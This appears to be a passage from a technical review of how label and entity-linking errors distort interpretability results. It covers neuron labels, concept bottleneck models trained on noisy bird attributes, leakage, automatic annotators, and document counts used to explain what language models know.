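Neuron 62 is the clearest case of a problem with words. It fired on 21.0% of the pictures for its label, "sideboard", which therefore failed. Dalal and colleagues later tested lower-ranked labels, and the same neuron fired on 83.6% of the pictures for "buffet". WordNet lists "buffet" and "sideboard" as names for the same piece of furniture, so both labels describe the neuron in the same way. But Google doesn't treat them as synonyms. A search for "buffet" presumably returns many pictures of food laid out on tables, and the neuron fires on 95.0% of dining rooms. If so, "buffet" passed where "sideboard" failed because the search for "buffet" returned pictures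 of a different meaning of the word.

The label for neuron 38, "letter_box, go_cart", may also have been tested with pictures of the wrong object, but the neuron fired hardly more often on pictures for the right one. WordNet lists "go-cart" as a synonym of "baby carriage", and the neuron's second description is "baby_buggy, baby_carriage", so the annotators probably meant a pram. An image search for "go cart" returns small racing cars. The neuron fired on 28.0% of the pictures for the first description and 32.3% of those for the second. It fired on 94.5% of the pictures for GPT-4's label, "Living Room".

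Other neurons also seem to respond to scenes. GPT-4's labels passed the 80% rule for 11 of the 30 neurons whose ECII labels failed, although GPT-4 worked from the same object names. Ten of those 11 labels name a scene, such as "Kitchen" or "Street Scene". ECII had little chance of finding these names, because the researchers linked images to the hierarchy only through their objects. For such neurons, the best label may have been missing from ECII's candidates even if every annotation and match was correct. Dalal and colleagues also think some neurons probably respond to colours, contrasts or round shapes, which a list of objects does not record.

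Neuron 20 fits this account. It fired on 5.7% of the pictures for "fire_hydrant" but on 68.9% of the pictures for "Street Scene". In ADE20K's street scenes, a hydrant is a small object near the edge of the picture, whereas an image search tends to return close-ups. Perhaps the neuron responds to streets, and the few pictures that activated it most happened to contain a hydrant. It could also respond to hydrants only when they are small and surrounded by a street. Testing the neuron on pictures of streets with and without hydrants would distinguish between these explanations.

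The style of the pictures may also matter. Dalal and colleagues show some of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate neuron 1. Most are computer-generated, while ADE20K consists of photographs. The effect could be larger for household objects, since a search for paper towels and a jar probably returns product photos that don't show a kitchen.

The pilot study contains a stronger hint of this. Dalal and colleagues selected its 29 neurons because each was active on more than half of the ADE20K images, yet ten of them fired less than 1% of the time on the Google pictures for their own labels. The study's labels included common words such as "table", "floor" and "chair". If "fired" means any activation above zero in both cases, wrong labels can hardly explain such a drop, because even random indoor pictures should have activated these neurons fairly often. The new pictures, or the way the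 researchers prepared them for the network, must have differed in some way.

The test could not have given much evidence for or against any label for neuron 60. The neuron fired on none of the pictures for "paper_towels, jar", on 0.6% of the pictures for GPT-4's label "Kitchen", and on between 1% and 2% of all other pictures. With rates this low, hardly any label could reach 80%, even a correct one.

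## Label errors in models trained on concepts

Unlike the scene classifiers in the earlier examples, a concept bottleneck model learns from the concept labels, so a wrong label changes what the model computes. Correcting the labels later doesn't change the model unless someone retrains it.

Such a model has two parts. A concept predictor turns a picture into scores $\hat c_1, \dots, \hat c_k$, each between 0 and 1, for concepts such as "black wings". An output layer, usually a linear one, then computes a total for each class $y$:

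$$S_y = b_y + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{yj}\,\hat c_j.$$

Training sets the weights $w_{yj}$ and the constants $b_y$, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. The products $w_{yj}\hat c_j$ show how much each concept contributed to a class's total, so they serve as the explanation of the prediction. A person who notices a wrong concept score can replace it with 0 or 1, and the output layer recomputes the totals.

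There are three common ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the output layer learns from the recorded concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of the finished concept predictor. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{\text{concept},\,j},$$

where $\lambda$ determines how much the concept labels count compared with the class labels.

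### The bird attributes in CUB

Many experiments on these models use CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes/no attributes, such as wing colours and beak shapes. Koh and colleagues describe the annotations as noisy. One non-expert crowdworker supplied each annotation, and some of the choices are hard to tell apart. For example, one worker might call a belly red while another calls it rufous (reddish-brown).

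Koh and colleagues take a majority vote on each attribute within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures are labeled as having black wings, all of them get that label. They then drop any attribute that fewer than ten species have, which leaves 112. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses the same vote because the original labels are "too noisy", but warns that the vote could harm fairness in some cases.

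Voting works very well against random slips. A species has about 30 training pictures. If each label independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of the 30 were wrong would be less than one in 10,000. But voting cannot remove a mistake that most workers share, and it can introduce new errors, which *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) calls "aggregation artifacts". If 45% of the workers call a belly red and 45% call it rufous, neither colour has a majority, so the belly gets no colour label from either group. The vote also gives male and female red-winged blackbirds the same wing labels, although males are black with a red shoulder patch and females are streaky brown.

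Voting also assigns a belly colour to a bird photographed from behind. CUB records which parts are visible, but Koh and colleagues use this information only when they test corrections, not in training.

### One wrong attribute, step by step

Suppose species A and species B both have rufous bellies and otherwise look alike. Most workers labelled A's belly red, but they labelled B's correctly. The output layer has learned a weight of 4 from "red belly" to species A and a weight of 4 from "rufous belly" to species B. The table shows what happens when the model classifies a new picture of species A.

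| Stage | Red belly | Rufous belly | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the picture shows | no | yes | The bird is species A |
| Training labels for species A | 1 | 0 | The model learns to call this colour red |
| Concept prediction | 0.9 | 0.1 | The stated reason is false |
| Class decision | adds 3.6 to A | adds 0.4 to B | The model answers A, which is right |
| After an expert's correction | 0 | 1 | A gets 0 and B gets 4, so the model answers B |

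The model names the species correctly until an expert corrects its concepts. A test of task accuracy would not reveal this fault, and neither would the usual test of corrections, in which researchers replace the model's concept scores with CUB's own labels. In this example, that would set "red belly" to 1 and make the right answer look even more reliable.

All pictures of a species have the same values for the 112 labels, so the labels together can identify the species even if some are wrong. Correcting every concept to its CUB label gives the output layer this complete set. High accuracy after such corrections shows that the sets differ between species, but not that they describe the birds correctly.

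### What random errors do to the model

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability, then trained models on the altered labels. They used CUB and AwA2, which has 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. The table gives their results for independent training.

| Labels flipped | CUB concept accuracy | CUB task accuracy | CUB task accuracy with every concept corrected | AwA2 concept accuracy | AwA2 task accuracy |
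|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

With 112 concepts, a concept accuracy of 85.4% means about 16 wrong answers per picture, compared with four for the model trained on the original labels. Label errors also affect some concepts much more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, as it does for about 23% of concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy is 39.6% for susceptible concepts and 98.6% for the rest.

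The susceptible concepts are also the ones that matter most for the decision. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all susceptible. If weight and susceptibility were unrelated, we would expect this in fewer than one species in 1,000.

Rare concepts are a likely reason for the pattern. Suppose 240 of 4,800 training pictures show an attribute. After 40% of the labels are flipped, 144 of those pictures are still labelled as showing it, but so are 1,824 of the others. Only about 7% of the pictures labelled as showing the attribute actually do. A model trained on such labels may tend to predict "absent", which is right for most attributes of a given bird but wrong for the few that identify it. Park and colleagues do not test this explanation, though they observe that flipping makes rare concepts appear far more often in the labels.

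Correcting the concepts cannot fully repair the model, because the output layer has also learned from wrong labels. At 40% noise, a model with every concept corrected does worse than the original model with no corrections. For Le Conte's sparrow, the concept "grey back" lost most of its weight in the output layer.

Comparing independent with sequential training shows how much of the drop in task accuracy comes from the output layer. At 30% noise on CUB, both reach a concept accuracy of 89.1%, but task accuracy is 47.0% with sequential training and 23.3% with independent training. By the earlier formula for measured shares, an ideal predictor trained on these labels would score a present concept 0.7 and an absent one 0.3. A sequentially trained output layer can adapt to such scores, whereas an independently trained one has only received zeros and ones as input during training. At 40% noise,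 however, task accuracy on CUB falls to 6.1% even with sequential training.

These results don't predict how CUB's own label errors affect models. Park and colleagues flipped labels independently, so pictures of the same species no longer have the same concept labels. Taking the majority vote after the flips, rather than before, would repair almost every label at 20% noise. The errors that remain in CUB after voting affect whole species, as in the rufous belly example. Park and colleagues also flipped labels within groups of related concepts, such as wing colours, and found similar damage, but this doesn't reproduce errors that a whole species shares.

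### Reducing the damage

Park and colleagues propose one remedy for training and another for use. In training, they replace the usual search for weights with low error by sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights $w$ whose error stays low even after the worst small change $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} \; L(w+\varepsilon).$$

They argue that this keeps weights and activations small, which limits the influence of wrong labels. When the model is in use, a person first corrects the most uncertain concepts, those with scores closest to 0.5.

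| CUB, 20% of labels flipped | No corrections | Ten random corrections | Ten most uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 50.3% | 62.1% | 82.0% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 54.2% | 65.6% | 85.1% |

Choosing which concepts to correct helps far more than changing the training. With the original labels and usual training, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts gives 87.0%, which recovers most of the loss at this noise level. At 40% noise, the two remedies together reach only 12.4%. These remedies are also unlikely to catch a mistake the model has learned consistently. In the species A example, "red belly" scores 0.9, so a person who starts with the most uncertain concepts may never check it.

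People can also make mistakes when they correct a model. Park and colleagues found that a model trained on the original labels tolerates a few wrong corrections, while one trained on noisy labels quickly gets worse. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares treating corrections as certain with allowing for a known chance of error. Suppose the model gives "red belly" a probability of 0.9, and a person who is wrong 20% of the time says the belly is not red. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to 0.69 instead of 0. Allowing for error helps the paper's own model. On CUB with a 20% error rate, it scores 93.7 on a measure of accuracy across many corrections, and no other model exceeds 84.0. But allowing for error made the results worse for some of the other models.

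### A training loss that reacts less to wrong labels

A correct label can become wrong during training. Developers often crop pictures at random to give a model more variety, and a crop may remove an animal's belly while the label for the belly's colour remains. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that developers use to train language models on human preferences. The adapted method assumes only that the recorded label is better than the model's guess, not that the label is correct.

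Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, whether that label is "present" or "absent". The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, is $-\log \pi$. Under the preference loss, the model first draws a guess at random according to its own probabilities. If the guess matches the record, nothing changes. If it differs, the loss is again $-\log \pi$. A mismatch has probability $1-\pi$, so the average gradient is the usual one multiplied by that factor:

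$$\text{usual loss: } \pi - 1, \qquad \text{preference loss: } (\pi-1)(1-\pi).$$

The size of the gradient tells us how strongly a label pulls on the model.

| Probability of the recorded label | Pull of the usual loss | Pull of the preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels shift the gradient no more under the preference loss than under the usual loss. This guarantee is weak, because halving the usual loss would satisfy it. The reduction is also smallest when a good model is trained on a wrong label, since $\pi$ is then low. The preference loss more plausibly helps because a wrong label's effect on the gradient shrinks quickly as the model starts to memorise the label and $\pi$ rises.

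The preference loss also makes the model less certain. Suppose a concept is visible in many similar pictures but is labelled absent in 20% of them. A model that can't memorise individual pictures predicts that the concept is present with the probability $q$ at which the labels' upward and downward pulls balance. For the usual loss, $0.8(1-q)=0.2q$, so $q=0.8$. For the preference loss, $0.8(1-q)^2=0.2q^2$, so $q\approx0.67$. Both models would still answer "present". Penaloza and colleagues also found that their loss tends to produce more uncertain scores.

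They flipped labels with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4 on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and found that the preference loss generally preserved accuracy better. They also tried two less uniform kinds of noise on CUB. In one, the flipping probability depended on the annotators' stated certainty, from 0.1 for the most certain labels to 0.4 for the least. In the other, they changed labels within groups, for example from brown wings to red wings.

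| Noise on CUB | Task accuracy, usual loss | Task accuracy, preference loss | Concept AUC, usual loss | Concept AUC, preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| By annotator certainty | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.876 | 0.913 |
| 10% of groups altered | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 40% of groups altered | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

The change of loss may not be the only reason for these gains. Penaloza and colleagues write that models trained with the preference loss also benefited from random corrections to 25% of the concepts during training, but they don't mention making such corrections for the ordinary bottleneck model.

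The last row also shows a limit of the method. With 40% of the groups altered, the preference loss keeps task accuracy within two points of the original, but the concept AUC falls from 0.952 to 0.695 (0.5 is chance). The model still recognises the birds, but the attributes used to explain its predictions are much less reliable.

### Right answers with worse reasons

Park and colleagues found the same split in their own jointly trained models. The table shows the results with 40% of the labels flipped.

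| Dataset | Training | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | independent | 85.4% | 4.0% |
| CUB | joint | 57.3% | 50.1% |
| AwA2 | independent | 75.3% | 41.9% |
| AwA2 | joint | 57.4% | 81.7% |

The flipped concept labels have conflicting effects on training that partly cancel out, while the class labels remain consistent. Training can therefore lower the joint loss by using the concept scores to carry information about the class, which researchers call leakage. For example, if two species of gull both have white bellies, the model might give one a score of 0.81 for "white belly" and the other 0.86. A reader would interpret both scores as "yes", but the output layer can use the difference to tell the gulls apart. Correcting a score to 1 removes this hidden information along with any error.

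A model trained on wrong labels can also keep most of its task accuracy if the labels are consistent. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to fill in the CUB attributes for each species without looking at individual pictures. Its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them reached a task accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 74.3% for the human labels. Randomly flipping only 20% of the labels reduced accuracy much more. This may be because ChatGPT gave each species a wrong but consistent set of labels, which the model could still learn to recognise.

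The 21.8% figure needs some caution because Park and colleagues do not define their measure of agreement. Random yes/no answers, with each equally likely, would agree with any list about 50% of the time, so the measure may count only the attributes that are present.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested VLG-CBM, a method that assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in pictures of those classes. When they replaced the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to the 76.7% accuracy of an ordinary network on CUB while using only one or two concepts per decision. If "bird pizza" can be present only in pictures of one species, learning to detect it is almost the same as learning to detect the species.

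When De Santis and colleagues annotated every concept on all pictures instead, accuracy fell substantially for both real concepts and random words. In their own method, real concepts did better than random words when about five concepts accounted for nearly all of a decision. With ten or more, the difference largely disappeared. Limiting the number of concepts per decision therefore reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

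### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input, so developers can use one instead of a paid annotator to label the concepts in a picture. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025) compared bottleneck models trained on such labels with one trained on expert labels. They gave every method the same list of concepts, so that differences in vocabulary would not affect the comparison.

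The automatic labels varied widely in quality. On CUB, Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text, reached a precision of 97% and a recall of 90% against the expert labels. On CelebA, the best annotator was LLaVA, with 69% and 67%. On Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, CLIP reached only 32% and 30%. Debole and colleagues suspect that these pictures differ too much from the annotators' training data.

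To measure leakage, they sorted the $k$ concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They then trained one simple classifier on the model's scores for the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the true labels for the same concepts. If the scores predict the class better than the true labels do, they must contain something extra:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F_1^{\text{scores}}(\ell)-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\,0\big).$$

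The constant $Z$ makes the maximum 1. Their other main measure is disentanglement, which is 1 if each score carries information about only one true concept and 0 if each score carries equal information about all of them. For example, a score for "bangs" that also depends on hair colour is entangled.

| Dataset | Source of training labels | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
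| Shapes3d | experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3d | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Shapes3d | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CelebA | experts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CelebA | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
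| CUB | experts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CUB | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| CUB | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

(The rows for CLIP show a method called label-free CBM. Debole and colleagues also tested a second CLIP-based method.)

On CelebA, where the task is to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other attributes, all the automatically labelled models predict gender at least as well as the expert-labelled one, but their concepts are much worse. A disentanglement of 0.21 is about what we would get if each score depended equally on 18 of the 39 concepts, whereas 0.74 corresponds to between two and three.

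The concept AUCs are more useful for comparing models than as absolute values. By the usual definition, an AUC of 0.17 would mean that examples without the concept tend to get higher scores than examples with it, and Debole and colleagues don't explain why so many AUCs are below 0.5.

Poor labels do not always increase measured leakage. On CUB, the model trained on expert labels has the highest measured leakage. Leakage may be hard to detect on this dataset because the true labels identify the species almost perfectly once enough of them are available. A model with a task F1 of 0.68 can hardly identify species better than those labels do, however its scores encode the species. On Shapes3d, the models trained with Grounding DINO and LLaVA have low leakage partly because their scores contain little information about the class.

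*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models can predict concepts accurately while basing those predictions on fragmented or mixed evidence. Models with better organised evidence were less sensitive to the background and responded more to corrections. The experiments tested the effect of having few labels and did not test the effect of wrong labels.

### Giving automatic annotators reference images

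De Santis and colleagues tested whether examples help an automatic annotator. They asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model that accepts images, to label 293 of the original 312 CUB attributes, using 25 pictures for each attribute. In one version it received only the attribute's name, and in another it also saw 25 pictures that CUB labels as having the attribute.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Agreement with CUB labels |
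|---|---|
| Name only, 25 pictures at once | 65.9% |
| Name and reference images, 25 pictures at once | 69.5% |
| Name and reference images, one picture at a time | 74.0% |

Labelling one picture at a time helps more than the reference images do, but requires 25 times as many requests. De Santis and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

Agreement with CUB understates GPT-4.1's accuracy if CUB's labels are often wrong. Suppose 15% of them are, and GPT-4.1's mistakes are unrelated to those errors. Even a perfect annotator would then agree with only 85% of the labels, and an agreement of 74.0% would imply an accuracy of about 84%. However, De Santis and colleagues chose the reference images using the same CUB labels, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4.1 learning what the crowdworkers called "rufous", including their mistakes.

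The researchers also replaced five of the 25 reference images with pictures that showed a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23.2% of new pictures with that other attribute and 19.8% of ordinary negative pictures. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test included only 293 pictures of the first kind (one per attribute), so it could have missed an increase of several percentage points.

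Task accuracy is a poor check on an annotator, as replacing GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5 shows. On CUB, the concept AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.74, with each trained model judged against its own annotator's labels. Task accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.4% when about five concepts explained each decision, and from 74.2% to 74.0% on average across a range of looser limits on the number of concepts. On ImageNet, which has five times as many classes, task accuracy with about five concepts fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. De Santis and colleagues suggest that leakage may hide more of the damage on CUB because its classes take less information to separate.

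## Entity linking errors in explanations that rest on text

An annotated image comes with a list of object names, so a program only has to match each name to a class. In ordinary text, the program must first find the names, but it can use the surrounding sentences to work out what each one means.

### Three steps, three kinds of error

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, use a biography of the American football player Josh Allen as an example. The text refers to Allen's team as "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team", and also mentions a hospital in the city of Buffalo. To link such a text to a knowledge base, a program takes three steps:

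1. It finds the mentions, which are the stretches of text that refer to something.
2. It lists candidate entries for each mention. For "Buffalo", these might be the team, the city and the animal.
3. It chooses a candidate from the context. A nearby "playoff" suggests the team, and a nearby "hospital" suggests the city.

In the first step, the program may miss "the team" or mark only part of a longer name. In the second, the right entry may be missing from the list, sometimes because it isn't in the knowledge base. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) compared a multilingual test collection with a large knowledge base and found that every language had some mentions with no entry, so even a perfect linker would have missed some. In the third step, the program may choose the city when the text refers to the team.

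These errors compound. If a program finds 90% of mentions, lists the right entry for 90% of those, and then chooses correctly 90% of the time, it links only $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$ of mentions correctly. If an explanation needs correct links for two different things, each mentioned once, the chance that both are correct is 53%, assuming independent errors.

Repetition can help, because the program has three chances to recognise each thing in a document that names both three times. If its errors were independent, it would recognise both things in 96% of such documents. But a program that mistakes "Buffalo" for the city once will probably do so again in the same document.

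### An anxiety scale in a claim about COVID

*An Entity-based Claim Extraction Pipeline for Real-world Biomedical Fact-checking* (Wührl, Grimminger and Klinger, 2023) measured how entity linking affects programs that check medical claims from Twitter. People on Twitter write "breathlessness" where medical papers use "dyspnea". The researchers hoped that replacing everyday words with official names from a large medical vocabulary would help the programs compare claims with evidence.

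People had already marked the mentions, so only the second and third steps could go wrong. The linker found an entry, right or wrong, for 495 of the 719 mentions (68.8%). The researchers checked 25 of the links by hand and found 15 correct, six wrong but related, and four unrelated. If those 25 are typical, the 719 mentions divide as follows.

| Result | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with the right name | about 297 | 41% |
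| Replaced with a wrong name | about 198 | 28% |
| Not linked, so left unchanged | 224 | 31% |

The first two rows are rough estimates because, with a sample of 25, the share of correct links could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

In one claim, "COVID cause of breathlessness", the linker correctly replaced "breathlessness" with "dyspnea" but replaced "COVID" with "Covi Anxiety Scale Clinical Classification". As a result, the fact-checking program evaluated whether an anxiety scale, rather than COVID, causes breathlessness.

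The average F1 score of five fact-checking models fell from 29.7 to 22.6 with the official names, and every model did worse. Precision hardly changed (80.5 to 82.2), but recall fell from 20.5 to 14.4. This suggests that the new names mostly stopped the models from reaching a verdict rather than reversing their verdicts. Wührl and colleagues think the unreliable linker is the main reason, but only a test with correct links could confirm this. Even the right names can produce odd claims, such as "pharmaceutical preparations causes thrombus".

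Errors in finding mentions also seem to reduce performance. In a separate experiment, the average F1 score was 28.7 when people marked the mentions and 16.2 when programs found the mentions and chose each tweet's main claim.

All these scores measure performance on fact-checking, a downstream task. The study did not test explanations of any model, so its results don't show how often linking errors make such explanations false.

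### Explaining what a model knows by counting documents

Language models answer some factual questions much better than others. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, attribute this to the number of training documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They identify these documents with the entity linker DBpedia Spotlight, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

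The counts are closely related to accuracy. The largest version of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the entity in the question and the one in the answer, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. People given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so questions about rare facts are not simply harder.

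To check the counts, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions and read one of the counted documents for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. The remaining 40% were irrelevant, either because the linker had chosen a wrong entry or because the text mentioned both entities without connecting them. The check doesn't separate these causes, so the 60% of documents that were relevant is not a measure of the linker's accuracy. The check also can't detect relevant documents that the linker missed.

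The rule for choosing a question's subject may add irrelevant documents even when every link is correct. If a question mentions several entities, the researchers choose the one that appears most often with the answer. One of their examples asks which New York building a certain architect designed. The answer is the Chrysler Building, which probably appears more often with New York than with its architect.

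In the strongest check, the researchers selected 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document they had counted for those questions, and retrained a model without them. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many documents but changed little on those with few, most of which the original model had also got wrong. The retrained model had 30% less training, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the result is good evidence that the linker found many of the documents that mattered.

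### What a wrong count would do

The retraining experiment supports the overall pattern, but an individual count can still be far off. Let $n$ be the true number of documents for a question and $r$ the share that the linker finds, ignoring false matches. The recorded count is $rn$, and since the researchers plot counts on a logarithmic scale, what matters is

$$\log(rn) = \log n + \log r.$$

If $r$ is the same for every question, the whole curve shifts sideways and keeps its shape. If $r$ varies from question to question but is unrelated to $n$ and to how well the model does, the curve becomes flatter. A straight line through the points then has the slope

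$$\text{measured slope} = \text{true slope} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log n)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log n) + \mathrm{Var}(\log r)}.$$

For example, if the variance of $\log r$ is a quarter of the variance of $\log n$, the measured slope is 80% of the true one.

The result for a single question can be much more misleading. Suppose accuracy rises by ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, from 25% at ten documents to 55% at 10,000. One subject has an ambiguous name, and the linker finds only 100 of its 10,000 documents. The model has a 55% chance of answering correctly, but the predicted chance based on the recorded count is 35%. A reader might conclude that the model learns this kind of fact unusually easily, when it has seen the fact 100 times as often as the records show.

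Kandpal and colleagues discard questions with a count of zero as probable linking errors. This removes the most obvious errors but keeps questions whose counts are above zero and still much too low. It may also remove questions about facts that really are absent from the training data.

Discarding cases with a count of zero can remove most of a dataset. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) used the same linker to study whether models answer a question correctly under one name for an entity but not under another. One model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. To relate such results to the training data, the researchers kept only the cases in which the linker had found the name there at least once. For one of the two training datasets, this left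 4,284 of 30,560 cases, or 14%. The other names may be missing from the training data, or the linker may have missed them.

In the remaining cases, accuracy was related both to how often the training data mentioned the person or thing under any name and to how often it used the particular name. For the largest model trained on that dataset, the total count had a correlation of 0.142 with accuracy after controlling for the count of the particular name, while the count of the particular name had a correlation of 0.074 after controlling for the total. Nishida and colleagues take this as evidence that models share knowledge between names. Linking errors could partly explain the result instead, since counts for a single name may be noisier than totals, and noise weakens a correlation. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis depends on the quality of the links.

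### Counting names instead of linked entries

Some studies count names directly. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever the names of the two things it relates appear in the same sentence. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studies how models compare countries, and adds up the counts for name variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". Including more variants finds more mentions, but also more false matches. A search for the country Jordan, for example, also finds basketball players with that name.

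Gottesman and colleagues measured this trade-off on Wikipedia. They compared simple text searches with an index of linked mentions, and used a language model to judge whether each retrieved passage was about the right person or thing. As they retrieved more passages, the share of correct ones fell to 84% for an exact search for the official name, and to 27% for a search that included other names and ignored capitalization. Buffalo's other names, for example, include "City of Light", which most people would take to mean Paris. With the linked index, the share stayed above 97%.

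The linked index benefits from hyperlinks that Wikipedia's editors add by hand, so the same method may be less accurate on other text. The researchers also found that counts of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than Wikipedia page views did. This agrees with the explanation from Kandpal and colleagues and makes it less likely that the overall pattern comes from errors in one linker.

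These comparisons measure the quality of the counts. My calculations of how wrong counts distort the explanation are inferences, not measurements.

 To measure the distortion directly, researchers could draw the accuracy curve twice for the same model and questions, changing only the linker.

### Labels for neurons in language models

The same errors could affect labels for neurons. Suppose a neuron in a language model fires on 100 passages about the Buffalo Bills, of which 50 contain the full name, 30 contain only "Buffalo" and 20 contain only "the team". A linker that takes "Buffalo" for the city and ignores "the team" records the football team in 50 passages and the city in 30. The neuron responds only to the football team, but it appears polysemantic, with a concept share of 0.5 for the right label. The size of the effect in practice would depend on the linker and the text.

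Free-text labels don't need an entity linker, but someone still has to decide what the words refer to. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Before testing the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", they had to decide whether it included 2000 and 2003. Another neuron, labelled "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". This label involved no knowledge base, so better entity linking would not have fixed it.

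### What linkers based on language models still get wrong

Newer linkers use language models to interpret the context. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (Hou, Zhang and Meng, 2025) presents one called DeepEL. A language model first describes what each mention seems to refer to, and an older linker uses both the description and the original text to find up to ten candidates. The language model then picks one or none. Finally, it checks each choice against the others in the same sentence and can revise it once.

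DeepEL with GPT-4 averaged an F1 score of 0.825 on ten test collections, compared with 0.799 for the best earlier system. The scores exclude mentions that have no entry in the knowledge base. DeepEL averaged 0.730 with the weaker GPT-3.5, so current models would probably do better than GPT-4. Hou and colleagues sort the remaining errors into four kinds.

| Kind of error | Mention | Reference answer | DeepEL's answer |
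|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | Stefani | Lady Gaga | Gwen Stefani |
| Too broad | Moscow | Moscow | Russia |
| Too narrow | Sony | Sony | Sony Music |
| No answer | Washington, D.C. | Washington, D.C. | none |

Some of these cases are debatable. Lady Gaga's birth name is Stefani Germanotta, so the reference answer could be right. Journalists also often write "Moscow" when they mean the Russian government. The list of examples doesn't include the sentences needed to decide these cases.

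The last three kinds of error were about equally common. The researchers trace them to descriptions that are too detailed or too general. For "Sony", the language model's description mentioned the company's many signed musicians, which led the model to choose the record company. However, the description step usually helps, and removing it lowered the average score to 0.799.

Linking a mention to an entry that is too broad can do more harm than choosing too broad a class in a class hierarchy, because the broader class is still correct. Moscow is not a kind of Russia, so linking "Moscow" to Russia is false. In a count of documents for the question "What is the capital of Russia?", a document that mentions both would seem to mention only Russia. Hou and colleagues measured linking accuracy, so this effect on an explanation is again an inference.

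### Links that are part of the explanation

In some systems, the links themselves explain the answer. *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) describes a system that decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A program translates each sentence into short statements, such as "man cry". A trained linker decides which statements in the first sentence imply or contradict statements in the second, and a logic program derives the answer from these links. The system links statements to each other rather than to a knowledge base, but the logic program uses the links as facts, just as concept induction uses a match between a label and a class.

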